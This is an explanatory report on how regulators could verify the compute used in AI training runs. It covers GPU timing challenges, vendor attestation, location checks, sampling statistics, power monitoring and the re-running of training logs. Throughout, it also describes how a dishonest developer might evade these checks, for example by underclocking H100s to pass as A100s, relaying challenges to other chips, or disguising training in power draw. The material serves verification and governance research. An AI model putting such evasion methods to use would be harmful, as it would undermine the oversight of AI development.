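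The test shows that the verifier's data stayed in place, but not that the rest of the memory was empty. An 80 GB H100 still has about 20 GB free, enough to run a seven-billion-parameter language model in a 16-bit format. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) similarly distinguishes a proof of space, which shows that a device has set aside a certain amount of memory, from a proof of erasure, which has to show that the device has overwritten what was there before. To rule out a hidden model, the verifier would have to fill nearly all the memory.

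### Testing a GPU that is already busy

Monfared and colleagues also ran their tests while the GPU was running language models. On the T4, hash puzzles took longer alongside TinyLlama, which used about 2 GB of memory, and longer still alongside a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which used about 9 GB. The sequential puzzles slowed down most when a model competed for the ordinary cores. On the H100, the matrix puzzles' timings changed when models made heavy use of the Tensor Cores.

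Running several kinds of puzzle could therefore show which part of a chip is busy, but not what it is doing. A slow answer might come from an undeclared training run, a declared one, or a chip with a lowered clock. The owner could also pause other work whenever a puzzle arrived. To deter this, the verifier would have to send puzzles often, which would also take computing time away from honest users.

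Response times in the residency test depend on how much memory is in use. Smaller models fitted beside the verifier's 60 GB of data and changed the response times less. The largest, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, needed more memory than the H100 had left, which pushed some of the verifier's data into host memory and delayed the response. The owner could have kept the data in HBM and moved part of the model out instead, but the model would have run much more slowly.

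The researchers compared the overhead of the challenges over ten-minute periods with language models running. The hash, sequential and matrix puzzles ran continuously and raised power and memory use. The hash and sequential puzzles also noticeably reduced how much text the models produced. The residency test added almost nothing to power use and barely slowed the models, because the GPU worked on it only when a challenge arrived.

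The test reserves sixty gigabytes, which is three quarters of an H100's memory, and a developer that trains large models would want nearly all of that memory. The test therefore suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips in the middle of a training run. If a developer declared 2,000 spare accelerators, for instance, a verifier could fill their memory and check at random that the data stayed there.

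Monfared and colleagues report no error rates for any of the tests. They show that the timings differ between conditions, but leave the choice of limits for each type of hardware to future work. Their statistical rule for hash puzzles predicts how often an honest chip should fail through bad luck, but not how many more failures temperature, drivers or network delays would cause. They also did not have a determined opponent try to cheat on the tests.

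### When another chip answers

An owner might also relay a task to another chip, and the designers of both systems considered this.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish between helpers inside and outside the machine. If the machine has several GPUs, they would test the most powerful one first and keep it under the verifier's control while testing the next, so that the first couldn't help. If the helper is elsewhere, the task and the answer take time to send, so they would shorten the test until the permitted margin was smaller than the network delay. The A100 test as they ran it does not meet this condition for a helper in the same data centre, because its margin is 2.3 milliseconds and a message between two machines there usually takes far less. Shortening the test also works only if the helper is not much faster than the declared chip.

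*Timing and Memory Telemetry* relies more on the type of work. Its hash puzzles need fast access to a lot of memory and its matrix puzzles need Tensor Cores, so a CPU would be too slow to help. To exclude other GPU models, Monfared and colleagues propose a GPU-class signature based on rounding differences. The GPU runs a fixed calculation, collects the rounding errors and hashes them into a code. It then uses the code to scramble the data for the residency test, so a GPU that rounds differently would produce different data and a wrong answer.

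The researchers say that this signature does not securely tie the test to the hardware. Because the calculation and its input are fixed, every GPU of the same model should produce the same signature, and an owner who had learned it could reuse it on another chip. Using new inputs for each test would help. The rounding also depends on NVIDIA's libraries, so a software update could change the signature and make a genuine chip fail.

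Another way to limit outside help is to replace one long task with many short ones. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* analyses a device with a powerful remote helper that can change anything in the device's memory between rounds, but the device must answer each round alone. A verifier can enforce that isolation only if each answer is due before a message could reach the helper and return. SAGE's half-second calculation is much too long for that, and very short rounds may not be possible on a GPU because it needs time to start a program.

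The signature can't rule out another GPU of the same model, so a verifier counting chips could send a different matrix puzzle to each of the 10,000 declared H100s at the same moment. Timely answers to all the puzzles would show that about 10,000 H100s' worth of matrix capacity was working on them. The owner couldn't use one chip to answer for two, but some answers could come from accelerators outside the declared cluster.

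## How marketplaces, data centres and vendors check accelerators in practice

Computing marketplaces already use timed challenges, though simpler ones than SAGE or the puzzles that Monfared and colleagues tested. These marketplaces rent out strangers' GPUs and pay the owners for what they supply, so they mainly have to catch owners who claim better hardware than they have.

### Falsely declared GPUs on io.net

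In April 2024, the marketplace io.net found that people had been registering non-existent GPUs in the hope of earning rewards. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that, according to chief executive Ahmad Shadid, about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the network had recently listed over half a million nodes. io.net later ran tests and put the number of verified nodes at 120,000, but cheats had passed those tests too. Shadid's final figure was about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and could be combined into clusters.

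Both articles rely on Shadid's account, and he was answering critics who had questioned io.net's numbers. Some of the other 108,000 "verified" nodes may have been real GPUs that were unsuitable for clusters, so the figures may overstate how often the tests failed. But even by the company's account, its first round of checks let through many fakes.

io.net's documentation page *Proof of Work* describes an hourly check. Each device has to solve a hash puzzle, which can take up to 15 minutes. The system also checks how much memory the device has, because different GPU models can solve puzzles at similar speeds.

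Honest owners sometimes fail the check. According to the page, a correctly configured device may run out of time through bad luck. Outdated drivers or another program on the GPU can cause errors, and Windows machines with more than three GPUs have a "high probability" of failing. The page gives no error rates. The check can also use up to a quarter of a device's time, which is tolerable for a GPU waiting for a customer but not for one in a training cluster.

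### Chutes and its matrix test

Chutes runs AI models for customers on GPUs owned by anonymous operators. To check a GPU, its software has the chip perform a series of matrix multiplications in its own memory and return numbers from the diagonals of the matrices. The time taken indicates the chip's speed, and the way the test uses memory indicates how much memory the chip has. The software then creates an encryption key from a random challenge and the GPU's UUID, an identification number, to tie later messages to the tested chip.

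Returning only the diagonals saves a lot of data, since a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries but only 10,000 on its diagonal. However, an operator could try to save work by calculating only the diagonal of a product, which at this size takes one ten-thousandth of the arithmetic. Chutes could prevent this by starting each multiplication from the full product of the one before, so that the operator needs every entry until the last step. Chutes calls the multiplications "consecutive", which suggests such a design, but the code for this part is not public.

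According to the documentation, the test makes it "impossible for a slow GPU to fake the performance of a fast one". That is plausible for a slow GPU working alone, but an operator might relay the task to a faster one elsewhere. The documentation doesn't mention whether anyone has tried to cheat this way, and it gives no error rates. The UUID adds little protection against a dishonest operator, because it normally comes from the vendor's driver, which the operator could alter. The test also uses clBLAS, a general matrix library for GPUs from several vendors, and probably leaves NVIDIA's Tensor Cores idle. If so, the result is weak evidence of the peak rate that matters for compute accounting.

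Chutes later added vendor attestation. Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes nine months of work on it. The new servers run customers' models in a confidential virtual machine. An Intel CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the server's owner can't read it, and NVIDIA's GPUs extend similar protection to the data they process. Chutes checks signed reports from the hardware when the virtual machine starts, when the server joins the network, and each time Chutes deploys a workload. The virtual machine can't unlock its disk until it passes the first check.

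The main purpose was to protect customers' data, but the signed reports also help against false declarations. Chutes still runs the matrix test and treats NVIDIA's report as a second proof of the GPU's model. Chutes says trusted hardware isn't enough on its own because it has had security flaws, it runs malicious code just as it runs any other code, and outsiders can't easily be sure what is running inside it. Agar acknowledges that users still have to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's designs and the services that verify the reports.

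### Why repeating the calculation often fails

A marketplace could also check an operator by running the same job on a second GPU and comparing the results bit by bit. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), who work for the marketplace Lilypad, explain in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* that this did not suit Lilypad because an honest operator could fail the comparison. Rounding differences between GPU models, drivers and software libraries can change one word of a language model's answer and then everything that follows.

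They tried comparing the meaning of the answers instead. A trusted computer runs the same prompt as the operator's GPU, and a program scores how similar the two answers are. With the best cut-off, this was right 76.5% of the time. An error rate of almost one in four is high for deciding whom to pay. The experiment used answers from two sizes of the Llama language model and unrelated answers from other conversations, so it tested which model produced an answer, not which GPU.

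Boniardi and colleagues left a hardware check for future work. It would compare a GPU's memory use and load over time with a reference pattern, but NVIDIA's own monitoring tool would supply the readings. They also ruled out relying on trusted hardware, because most consumer GPUs don't have it.

A program that fixes the order of its additions will normally produce identical bits on the same model of chip with the same software, so the claim that exact comparison can't work even under those conditions goes too far. To repeat part of a training run, a verifier would therefore need a few accelerators of the declared model, a copy of the developer's software, and a training program written to give repeatable results.

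### How Microsoft finds faulty machines

A cloud company that buys its own accelerators knows which models it has, but it still has to find machines that run slower than they should. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Microsoft built for this, also known as Anubis. By then, Microsoft had used it in its Azure cloud for two years, on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

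Data centres have built-in spare parts, which can hide faults. If one of several network links fails, the others carry its traffic, and customers may notice nothing until more links fail. Microsoft therefore tests machines with SuperBench before handing them to customers. SuperBench first measures individual components, including matrix multiplication, GPU memory transfers, disks and network links. It then briefly trains well-known AI models, such as BERT and GPT-2, and records the speed. Some tests run on one machine and others on several.

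Combined tests can find faults that separate tests miss. On some A100 machines, the GPUs ran at normal speed when they only calculated or only exchanged data, but slowed down when they did both at once. A verifier who tested only matrix multiplication would have missed this, even though training requires both.

SuperBench bases its norms on results from the machines being tested, because a datasheet doesn't reliably predict how fast a real workload will run. For each benchmark, it finds the machine whose results are most similar to those of the other machines and uses that machine's results as the norm. It excludes any machine whose similarity to the norm is 0.95 or less, chooses a new norm from the rest, and repeats this until every remaining machine is above 0.95.

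Suppose five machines score 98, 99, 100, 101 and 70, and similarity is the smaller score divided by the larger. The machine that scored 99 is the norm. The machine that scored 70 has a similarity of 0.71 to the norm and fails, while the others have similarities of at least 0.98. The real system compares the whole range of speeds recorded during a run, since an average could hide a temporary slowdown. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the scaling needed to keep similarity between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.95 may not correspond exactly to a 5% difference in speed.

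Over 90 days, Microsoft ran the full set of tests on about 3,000 new machines with eight A100s each and classed 10.36% of the machines as defective. The table shows some of the tests, and its last column gives the average similarity between healthy machines.

| Test | Machines it flagged | Similarity of healthy machines |
|---|---|---|
| Network adapter | 6.04% | 99.96% |
| Transfers between the CPU and GPU | 2.03% | 99.68% |
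| Training BERT | 1.59% | 99.39% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.53% | 99.19% |
| Matrix multiplication during data exchange | 0.33% | 97.88% |
| Matrix multiplication alone | 0.23% | 99.44% |

Most of the faults were in the network, and only about seven machines failed the plain matrix test. Healthy machines differed very little, partly because Xiong and colleagues had already removed the outliers. Sinha and colleagues found that individual V100s can differ by several per cent. But even the two versions of the H100 differ by about a quarter in peak speed, so ordinary variation should rarely make one look like the other. A few slow chips in a large cluster are probably faulty, but if thousands are equally slow, the cause is more likely a setting or a different model.

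A verifier couldn't rely on SuperBench results from a developer's cluster alone. If the developer had lowered the clock on every chip, SuperBench would learn the lower speed as normal and flag nothing. The verifier would need a norm from machines outside the developer's control. SuperBench also flags new results only when they are worse than the norm, while a verifier would have to look for chips that are faster than expected, as a sign of under-declaration.

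The paper also points to a possible problem for device fingerprints based on memory delays, which could change after an ordinary repair. The A100's HBM has spare rows of memory cells, which the chip uses to replace failing rows without any change visible to software. About 3% of Microsoft's machines had replaced rows after one to ten memory errors, and another 0.18% after more than ten. Of the machines with more than ten errors, 83% ran some workloads more slowly.

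Testing also takes machine time. In a simulated 30-day month, running every test before each job and after each failure took about 100 hours per machine. Choosing tests according to each machine's risk of failure reduced this to 8 hours, or about 1% of the month. A data centre that already runs such tests would have a long record of its machines' speeds. An inspector could ask to see this record, but the operator would have controlled it throughout.

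### How NVIDIA's attestation works

Each of NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can produce a digital signature that identifies it. Each chip gets its own secret key at the factory, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to create them.

Intel (2026) describes the later steps in the documentation for its verification service, which can check an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs together. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that prevents the owner from replaying an old report. The NVIDIA driver passes the nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report containing the nonce and measurements of the GPU's state, mostly hashes of firmware and settings.

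The verifier then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to NVIDIA's root key, which NVIDIA uses to vouch for all the others. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been withdrawn. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and firmware. If everything matches, the verifier has strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware produced the response. The check takes about half a minute.

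Intel's sample result lists a model, a device number, the driver and firmware versions, and whether each check succeeded. It does not include operations performed, hours of use or utilisation, so it helps a verifier recognise and count chips but does not show what they computed.

Even the model name may be too general. The sample gives "GB100", which is a die design rather than a product such as the B200. If reports from Hopper chips follow the same pattern, an H100 and an H20 would have the same model name, although their arithmetic speeds are very different. The firmware version might distinguish them, or NVIDIA could look up the device number in its sales records.

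The process depends on NVIDIA at almost every step. Intel also offers a version that checks the GPU's evidence locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken related hardware protections.

### Fleet monitoring and location checks

NVIDIA offers attestation as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends data on utilisation, power, temperature and errors to NVIDIA. The service also verifies each GPU's signed measurements daily or on request. It can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

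The utilisation data is closer to what compute accounting needs, but NVIDIA mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements. The program that collects the rest runs on the owner's server, and its source code is public so that owners can see what it sends. A dishonest owner could try to alter the program to report lower utilisation.

Fleet Intelligence can also help check where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a server at a known location sends a message to the chip, times the reply, and uses the chip's signature to confirm which chip answered. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away, given the speed of signals in optical fibre. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according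 to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company had not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse.

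The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill.

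Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) explains that the Act allows site inspections and sworn statements as alternatives to vendor attestation. In March 2026, a trade association that includes NVIDIA called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said NVIDIA had told him privately that it could meet them. NVIDIA did not confirm this, but its November announcement suggests that location checks are at least feasible for some of its customers.

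These measures are meant to stop smuggling, but they could also help with compute accounting, because a reliable list of where chips are would make it harder to hide a second cluster. However, the Act covers chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't produce such a list for developers that train models in the United States.

### Choosing between signatures and measurements

Where available, vendor attestation is usually a better way to identify a chip than a microbenchmark. It takes seconds rather than minutes, needs no reference measurements, and gives every chip a number that is very hard to forge. The best published fingerprint for data-centre GPUs has been tested on only 24 H200s. A regulator that trusts NVIDIA and wants to count recent NVIDIA chips would get the same answer from attestation, faster and with more certainty.

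Many accelerators can't provide such an attestation report. NVIDIA's system starts with Hopper, so it excludes the A100. A developer that wants to under-declare its H100s would naturally present them as A100s. The missing signature wouldn't look suspicious, and the verifier would have to rely on measurements. Chips from other companies need their own attestation systems, and if Google trained a model on its own TPUs, a signature from Google would come from the party under inspection.

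Governments may also refuse to rely on another country's vendor. When NVIDIA's location software became public in December 2025, Chinese regulators asked whether it could serve as a monitoring tool, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips had any hidden access. A government that doubts this denial would have similar reasons to doubt a report signed with NVIDIA's keys, particularly if the report concerned an American developer. That government could instead write its own speed test and run it on its own computer.

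Signed reports and speed tests can each make up for a weakness in the other. A signed report can show that a GPU is running approved firmware, which rules out altered firmware as a way to fake the test result. The speed test can distinguish an H100 from an H20 if the report names only the die they share. If the two conflict, for instance because a chip with an H100's device number performs like an A100, the verifier would know to look for a partition, a lowered clock or a fault before accepting either result.

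## From evidence about chips to a figure for a training run

Signed reports and speed tests can establish what kind of chip is in a rack today. To conclude that a training run used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a verifier also has to accept that the tested chips took part in the run, that they had the same clock speed, firmware and working multiprocessors then as in the test, that the developer declared every other chip it used, and that the figures for hours and utilisation are right.

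Any of these can be false even if the test result is correct. The speed test also has its own weakness, which matters most when the law limits compute.

### Why a speed test gives only a lower limit

An owner can slow a chip down but can't make it run faster than its peak speed, so a speed test gives only a lower limit on the chip's capability. That is enough to catch an owner who overstates a chip's capability, because an A100 can't reach H100 speeds.

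To enforce a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a regulator needs an upper limit on what a developer's chips could have done. A speed test gives only a lower limit, because the developer can slow the chips down while they are tested. A developer that declares its 10,000 H100s as A100s can pass every test for A100 speed by running them at a third of their full speed. Its training run can then use 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP while it reports 9.7 × 10^24.

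A single result well above 312 TFLOP/s would still expose the false declaration, and the training run itself could produce one. At six operations per parameter per token, 10,000 A100s running at their full peak could process at most 1.3 million tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters. The disguised H100s, at 40% utilisation, would process 1.65 million. If the developer had to report its progress every day, an honest report would contradict its hardware declaration. It could report fewer tokens, but the verifier might discover the lie by re-running part of the training.

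### Where an upper limit could come from

Lowering the clock doesn't change a chip's cache sizes or how it rounds numbers. If these match an H100's, the verifier can calculate that design's maximum speed. The H100's die has 144 multiprocessors, of which the SXM version uses 132. With all 144 working at the usual clock speed, it would reach about 1,080 TFLOP/s. That maximum holds however many multiprocessors the owner has switched off.

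But the verifier has to recognise the chip's design first, and an owner can interfere with that. Software can make an L1 cache look smaller, hide part of an L2 cache behind a partition, or imitate another chip's rounding. A cache too large for an A100 is therefore good evidence that the chip isn't an A100, while a cache of the right size is weaker evidence that it is.

Physical inspection doesn't depend on the owner's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers how to check a chip if its designer publishes false specifications. Comparing the chip with a known one would give an approximate check. For a precise check, a laboratory could strip off the chip's layers, scan them under a microscope, and work out how many operations the circuits can do per clock cycle. The clock speed could come from electromagnetic measurements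 on a running chip.

A scan like this would also reveal disabled units, so it could give the firmest upper limit. But it destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies at once and exposing a different layer on each, which saves time but destroys more chips. The results would apply to the rest of the cluster only if the verifier chose the samples at random.

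Power use gives another ceiling on compute, because every operation takes energy. NVIDIA rates the H100 SXM at up to 700 watts and the A100 SXM at 400. Suppose a trusted meter shows that 10,000 supposed A100s averaged 400 watts each for 90 days, or 3.1 × 10^13 joules in total. That is enough for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at an A100's rated 0.78 TFLOP per joule, or 4.4 × 10^25 at an H100's 1.41. Even the higher figure isn't a strict limit, because chips usually do more operations per joule at lower clock speeds. The verifier has to know the chip type to convert energy into FLOP, but the chip type is what it was trying to find out.

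*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines this problem for a verifier with a perfect meter. The prover controls the numbers the chip multiplies, their format, the clock speed and the idle states, so it can vary how much energy each operation takes. The analysis also has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter can't confirm it.

Purchase records are simpler. An invoice for 10,000 H100s is strong evidence against a developer that declares A100s, and changing the chips' clock settings does not alter it. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier where employees can report it. Invoices set an upper limit only if the verifier has all of them. They are least useful for checking a company that designs its own accelerators.

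### How many chips to test

A verifier doesn't have to test every chip. If a fraction p of the chips is misdeclared and the verifier tests n chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya uses this formula to show that a small sample can be enough. If 1% of the chips are misdeclared, 300 tests find at least one of them with 95.1% probability. The number of tests needed hardly depends on the cluster's size, so 300 would also be enough for 100,000 chips.

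The calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test catches a misdeclared chip only some of the time, the verifier has to multiply p by that detection rate.

| Detection rate of the test | Chance that 300 tests find at least one | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 80% | 91.0% | 373 |
| 50% | 77.8% | 598 |
| 20% | 45.2% | 1,497 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The last row describes an H100 that slows to A100 speed whenever someone tests it. Testing all 10,000 chips would not help.

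Correctly declared chips can also fail. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 300 tests on a cluster with no misdeclared chips would produce three failures on average, as many as error-free tests would produce if 1% of the chips were misdeclared. Repeating the failed tests would clear most of the correctly declared chips, if the errors were random.

Which chips the verifier tests also matters. Accelerators often come in servers of eight, and a dishonest owner might well replace whole servers. If the verifier reaches its 300 chips by testing every chip in 38 servers, it has made only 38 random choices, and its chance of finding a 1% misdeclaration falls to 32%.

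However, if 1% of a cluster's declared A100s are really H100s, its compute is only 2.2% higher than declared. The error would exceed the EU's 30% margin only if about 14% of the declared A100s were H100s, and 21 perfect tests would find at least one of those with 95% probability. Even if each test detected only one in ten disguised H100s, 216 tests would be enough. For compute accounting, a test that a disguised H100 can't reliably pass therefore matters more than a large sample.

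Even testing all 10,000 chips takes only about 0.01% of the 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day run. The share rises if other chips have to wait, as they may when thousands are training one model in step. Testing 300 chips one after another while the whole cluster stood idle would use 750,000 chip-hours, or 3.5% of the total. Testing all the chips at once during a single pause would use fewer chip-hours and would also stop the owner from moving chips between tests.

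### Whether the tested chips did the training

Visits at random times during a training run are better evidence of which chips were used than a later inspection, because an inspection in March can't show which chips trained a model in January. If the owner had other chips in place for 10% of the run, each visit would have a 10% chance of finding them, and 29 visits would have a 95% chance of finding them at least once. This works for chips that take hours to move, but not for a clock setting or for hidden capacity that software can unlock, because the owner can change those back before the test starts.

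In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep a record of the training they take part in. At random moments, each chip's firmware would briefly stop the chip and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The owner would store the copy, and the firmware would keep a hash of it. An inspector would later choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with a directory of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.

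For each hash, the developer would have to supply a training transcript: the data in order, the settings, and weights saved along the way. The transcript must lead to weights that match the hash. A chip holds millions or billions of weights, so a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. A match therefore links a particular chip to a particular run, which a speed test can't do.

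Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s spreads a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP over a year. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the run needs 314 chips, or 0.31%. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in any 30 days. Inspecting one chip at random therefore has about a 0.30% chance of finding evidence of the run, and 771 inspections over the year would have a 90% chance of finding some. Inspectors would need only 60 inspections to detect a run 13 times as large, because it occupies more chips.

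The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. The scheme also needs chips that won't run firmware without the logging function, and a chip maker willing to sign only firmware that includes it. Shavit cites as a precedent NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which failed within weeks on the RTX 3060.

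### Chips and work that nobody declared

Even perfect evidence about the declared chips is incomplete if the developer has others. Baker and colleagues distinguish the problem of hidden clusters from that of undeclared work on clusters the verifier knows about.

Shavit proposes looking for hidden clusters by tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient training. Inspectors could count the chips there and record each transfer, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. But by 2023 hundreds of thousands of accelerators had already been sold, and governments might not be able to locate them all.

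Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists 529 contributors, and anyone who knows about a hidden cluster might report it. This safeguard may weaken as AI systems do more of the engineering. Chip measurements can help only a little here, by confirming that a chip is the model listed in the directory.

Power readings are more useful for detecting undeclared work on known clusters than for counting FLOP. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and needs no access to the chip. A program learned what the current looked like when the GPU was idle or running a finished model, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that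 contained training, even with five methods of disguise, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording the program learned from, later training could look normal.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in the power supply of a whole data centre. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The only disguise that worked, varying the work in each step enormously, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

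Both studies begin to fill a gap that Ansari noted in April 2026, when no published study had measured false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. Their methods show whether a cluster is training, but not how many FLOP the training takes. They would therefore not expose a developer that openly trains a model but misstates its chips.

### How the errors combine

The compute formula multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak rate and the utilisation, so an error in any one of them changes the total by the same percentage. Suppose the verifier knows the number of chips to within 1%, the time to within 2%, the peak rate to within 5% and utilisation to within 15%. If the errors are independent, the usual estimate of the combined error is

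√(1² + 2² + 5² + 15²) ≈ 16%

Utilisation accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. A dishonest developer, however, would push every figure in the same direction, and the true total could then be 24% above the estimate (1.01 × 1.02 × 1.05 × 1.15 ≈ 1.24). If utilisation were uncertain by 25% instead of 15%, the worst case would be 35%, outside the EU's margin. Mistaking an H100 for an A100 changes the estimated total by a factor of 3.2, an error that more precise figures for the other terms can't correct.

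Errors in the peak rate and utilisation can also cancel out. If a chip achieves 400 TFLOP/s during training, its utilisation is about 40% if its peak is 989 TFLOP/s, or 20% if its peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s, and multiplying peak by utilisation gives about 400 either way. A verifier who knows the speed achieved in training can therefore calculate the run's total compute without knowing the chip's class, but needs the class to judge whether the chips had time to do anything else.

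Baker and colleagues describe how to make that judgement. The verifier first confirms the number of operations in the declared workloads, then calculates how many chip-hours those operations would take at the highest plausible utilisation. The developer has to explain the remaining chip-hours.

Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100s declares a run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, an H100 does 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the run accounts for 5.5 million of the 21.6 million chip-hours, and the developer has to explain the other 16.1 million. If the developer has convinced inspectors that the chips are A100s, the same run appears to account for 17.3 million chip-hours, and the remaining 4.3 million could easily be ordinary inefficiency.

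The best plausible utilisation is hard to set because, as Baker and colleagues note, utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. A high assumption would leave honest but inefficient developers with hours they can't explain, and a low one would let others hide work. They suggest helping honest developers make their software more efficient, or comparing power use and other physical signals with what the declared work should produce.

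### Re-running part of the training

A developer's records can provide a compute total that doesn't depend on the hardware. If a transcript shows how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processed, the verifier can calculate the FLOP, but then has to check that the transcript is genuine.

Shavit builds on a method called proof-of-learning, in which the verifier picks pairs of saved checkpoints and repeats only the training between them. If the result is close to the later checkpoint, that part of the transcript passes. The match is only approximate because chips round differently, and researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass. It is hard to require exact repetition because, as *OVIG* (2026) notes, the techniques that make results repeatable can raise the cost of training.

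*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical results from different types of GPU. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs, rounds after each stage, and logs the rounding. An auditor who repeats the work on another GPU follows the log wherever the two GPUs might round differently.

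Suppose the final format allows only whole numbers. The trainer's GPU computes 2.4999, which rounds down to 2, while the auditor's computes 2.5001, which would round up to 3. The trainer logged "down", so the auditor also rounds down to 2. The trainer logs a direction only when a result is far enough from a whole number. If it logged "down" for 2.0001, an auditor whose GPU computed 1.9999 would round down to 1 instead of 2.

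Srivastava and colleagues tested this on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and adapted GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Each pair of GPUs ended with identical weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long.

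The overhead could be much higher for a frontier model. The experiments used FP64 for intermediate calculations, which an H100's matrix units run at about a fifteenth of their BF16 rate. Frontier training also involves thousands of chips working together, which Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work.

The method lets a verifier check a run without owning the developer's type of chip, but it also removes evidence about the hardware. The final weights are the same whichever GPU produced them, so a verifier can't tell from their last digits whether it was an A100 or an H100. The log may still contain a trace of the GPU type, because an auditor using the same type as the developer should need no corrections. This is untested, and a developer could create a new log by repeating the run on another GPU. When Srivastava and colleagues kept fewer digits, the auditor needed no corrections on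 any GPU, so this trace would disappear.

Cankaya prefers to keep the differences and reproduce them. The developer records the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch sizes. The verifier then emulates the original arithmetic, including its rounding. If the developer named the wrong chip, the emulated results should not match the original ones. Cankaya has demonstrated this for running a four-billion-parameter model but not for training one. Faking another chip's rounding throughout a training run would take far more computing than faking it in one short test.

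### What the verification proposals assume about chips

Each of the larger proposals needs some way of knowing which chips it is dealing with.

| Proposal | How the verifier identifies a chip | Where the compute figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Serial number and a directory of owners | Training transcripts matched to snapshots |
| Baker and colleagues | Records from factory to disposal, with physical checks of the specifications | Declared operations compared with chip-hours, power or other signals |
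| Petrie and colleagues | Secret key inside a tamper-proof enclosure | Signed totals from a processor beside the chip |
| Cankaya | Guards, cameras and inspections, plus a declared model that must reproduce the results | Re-running samples of recorded work |

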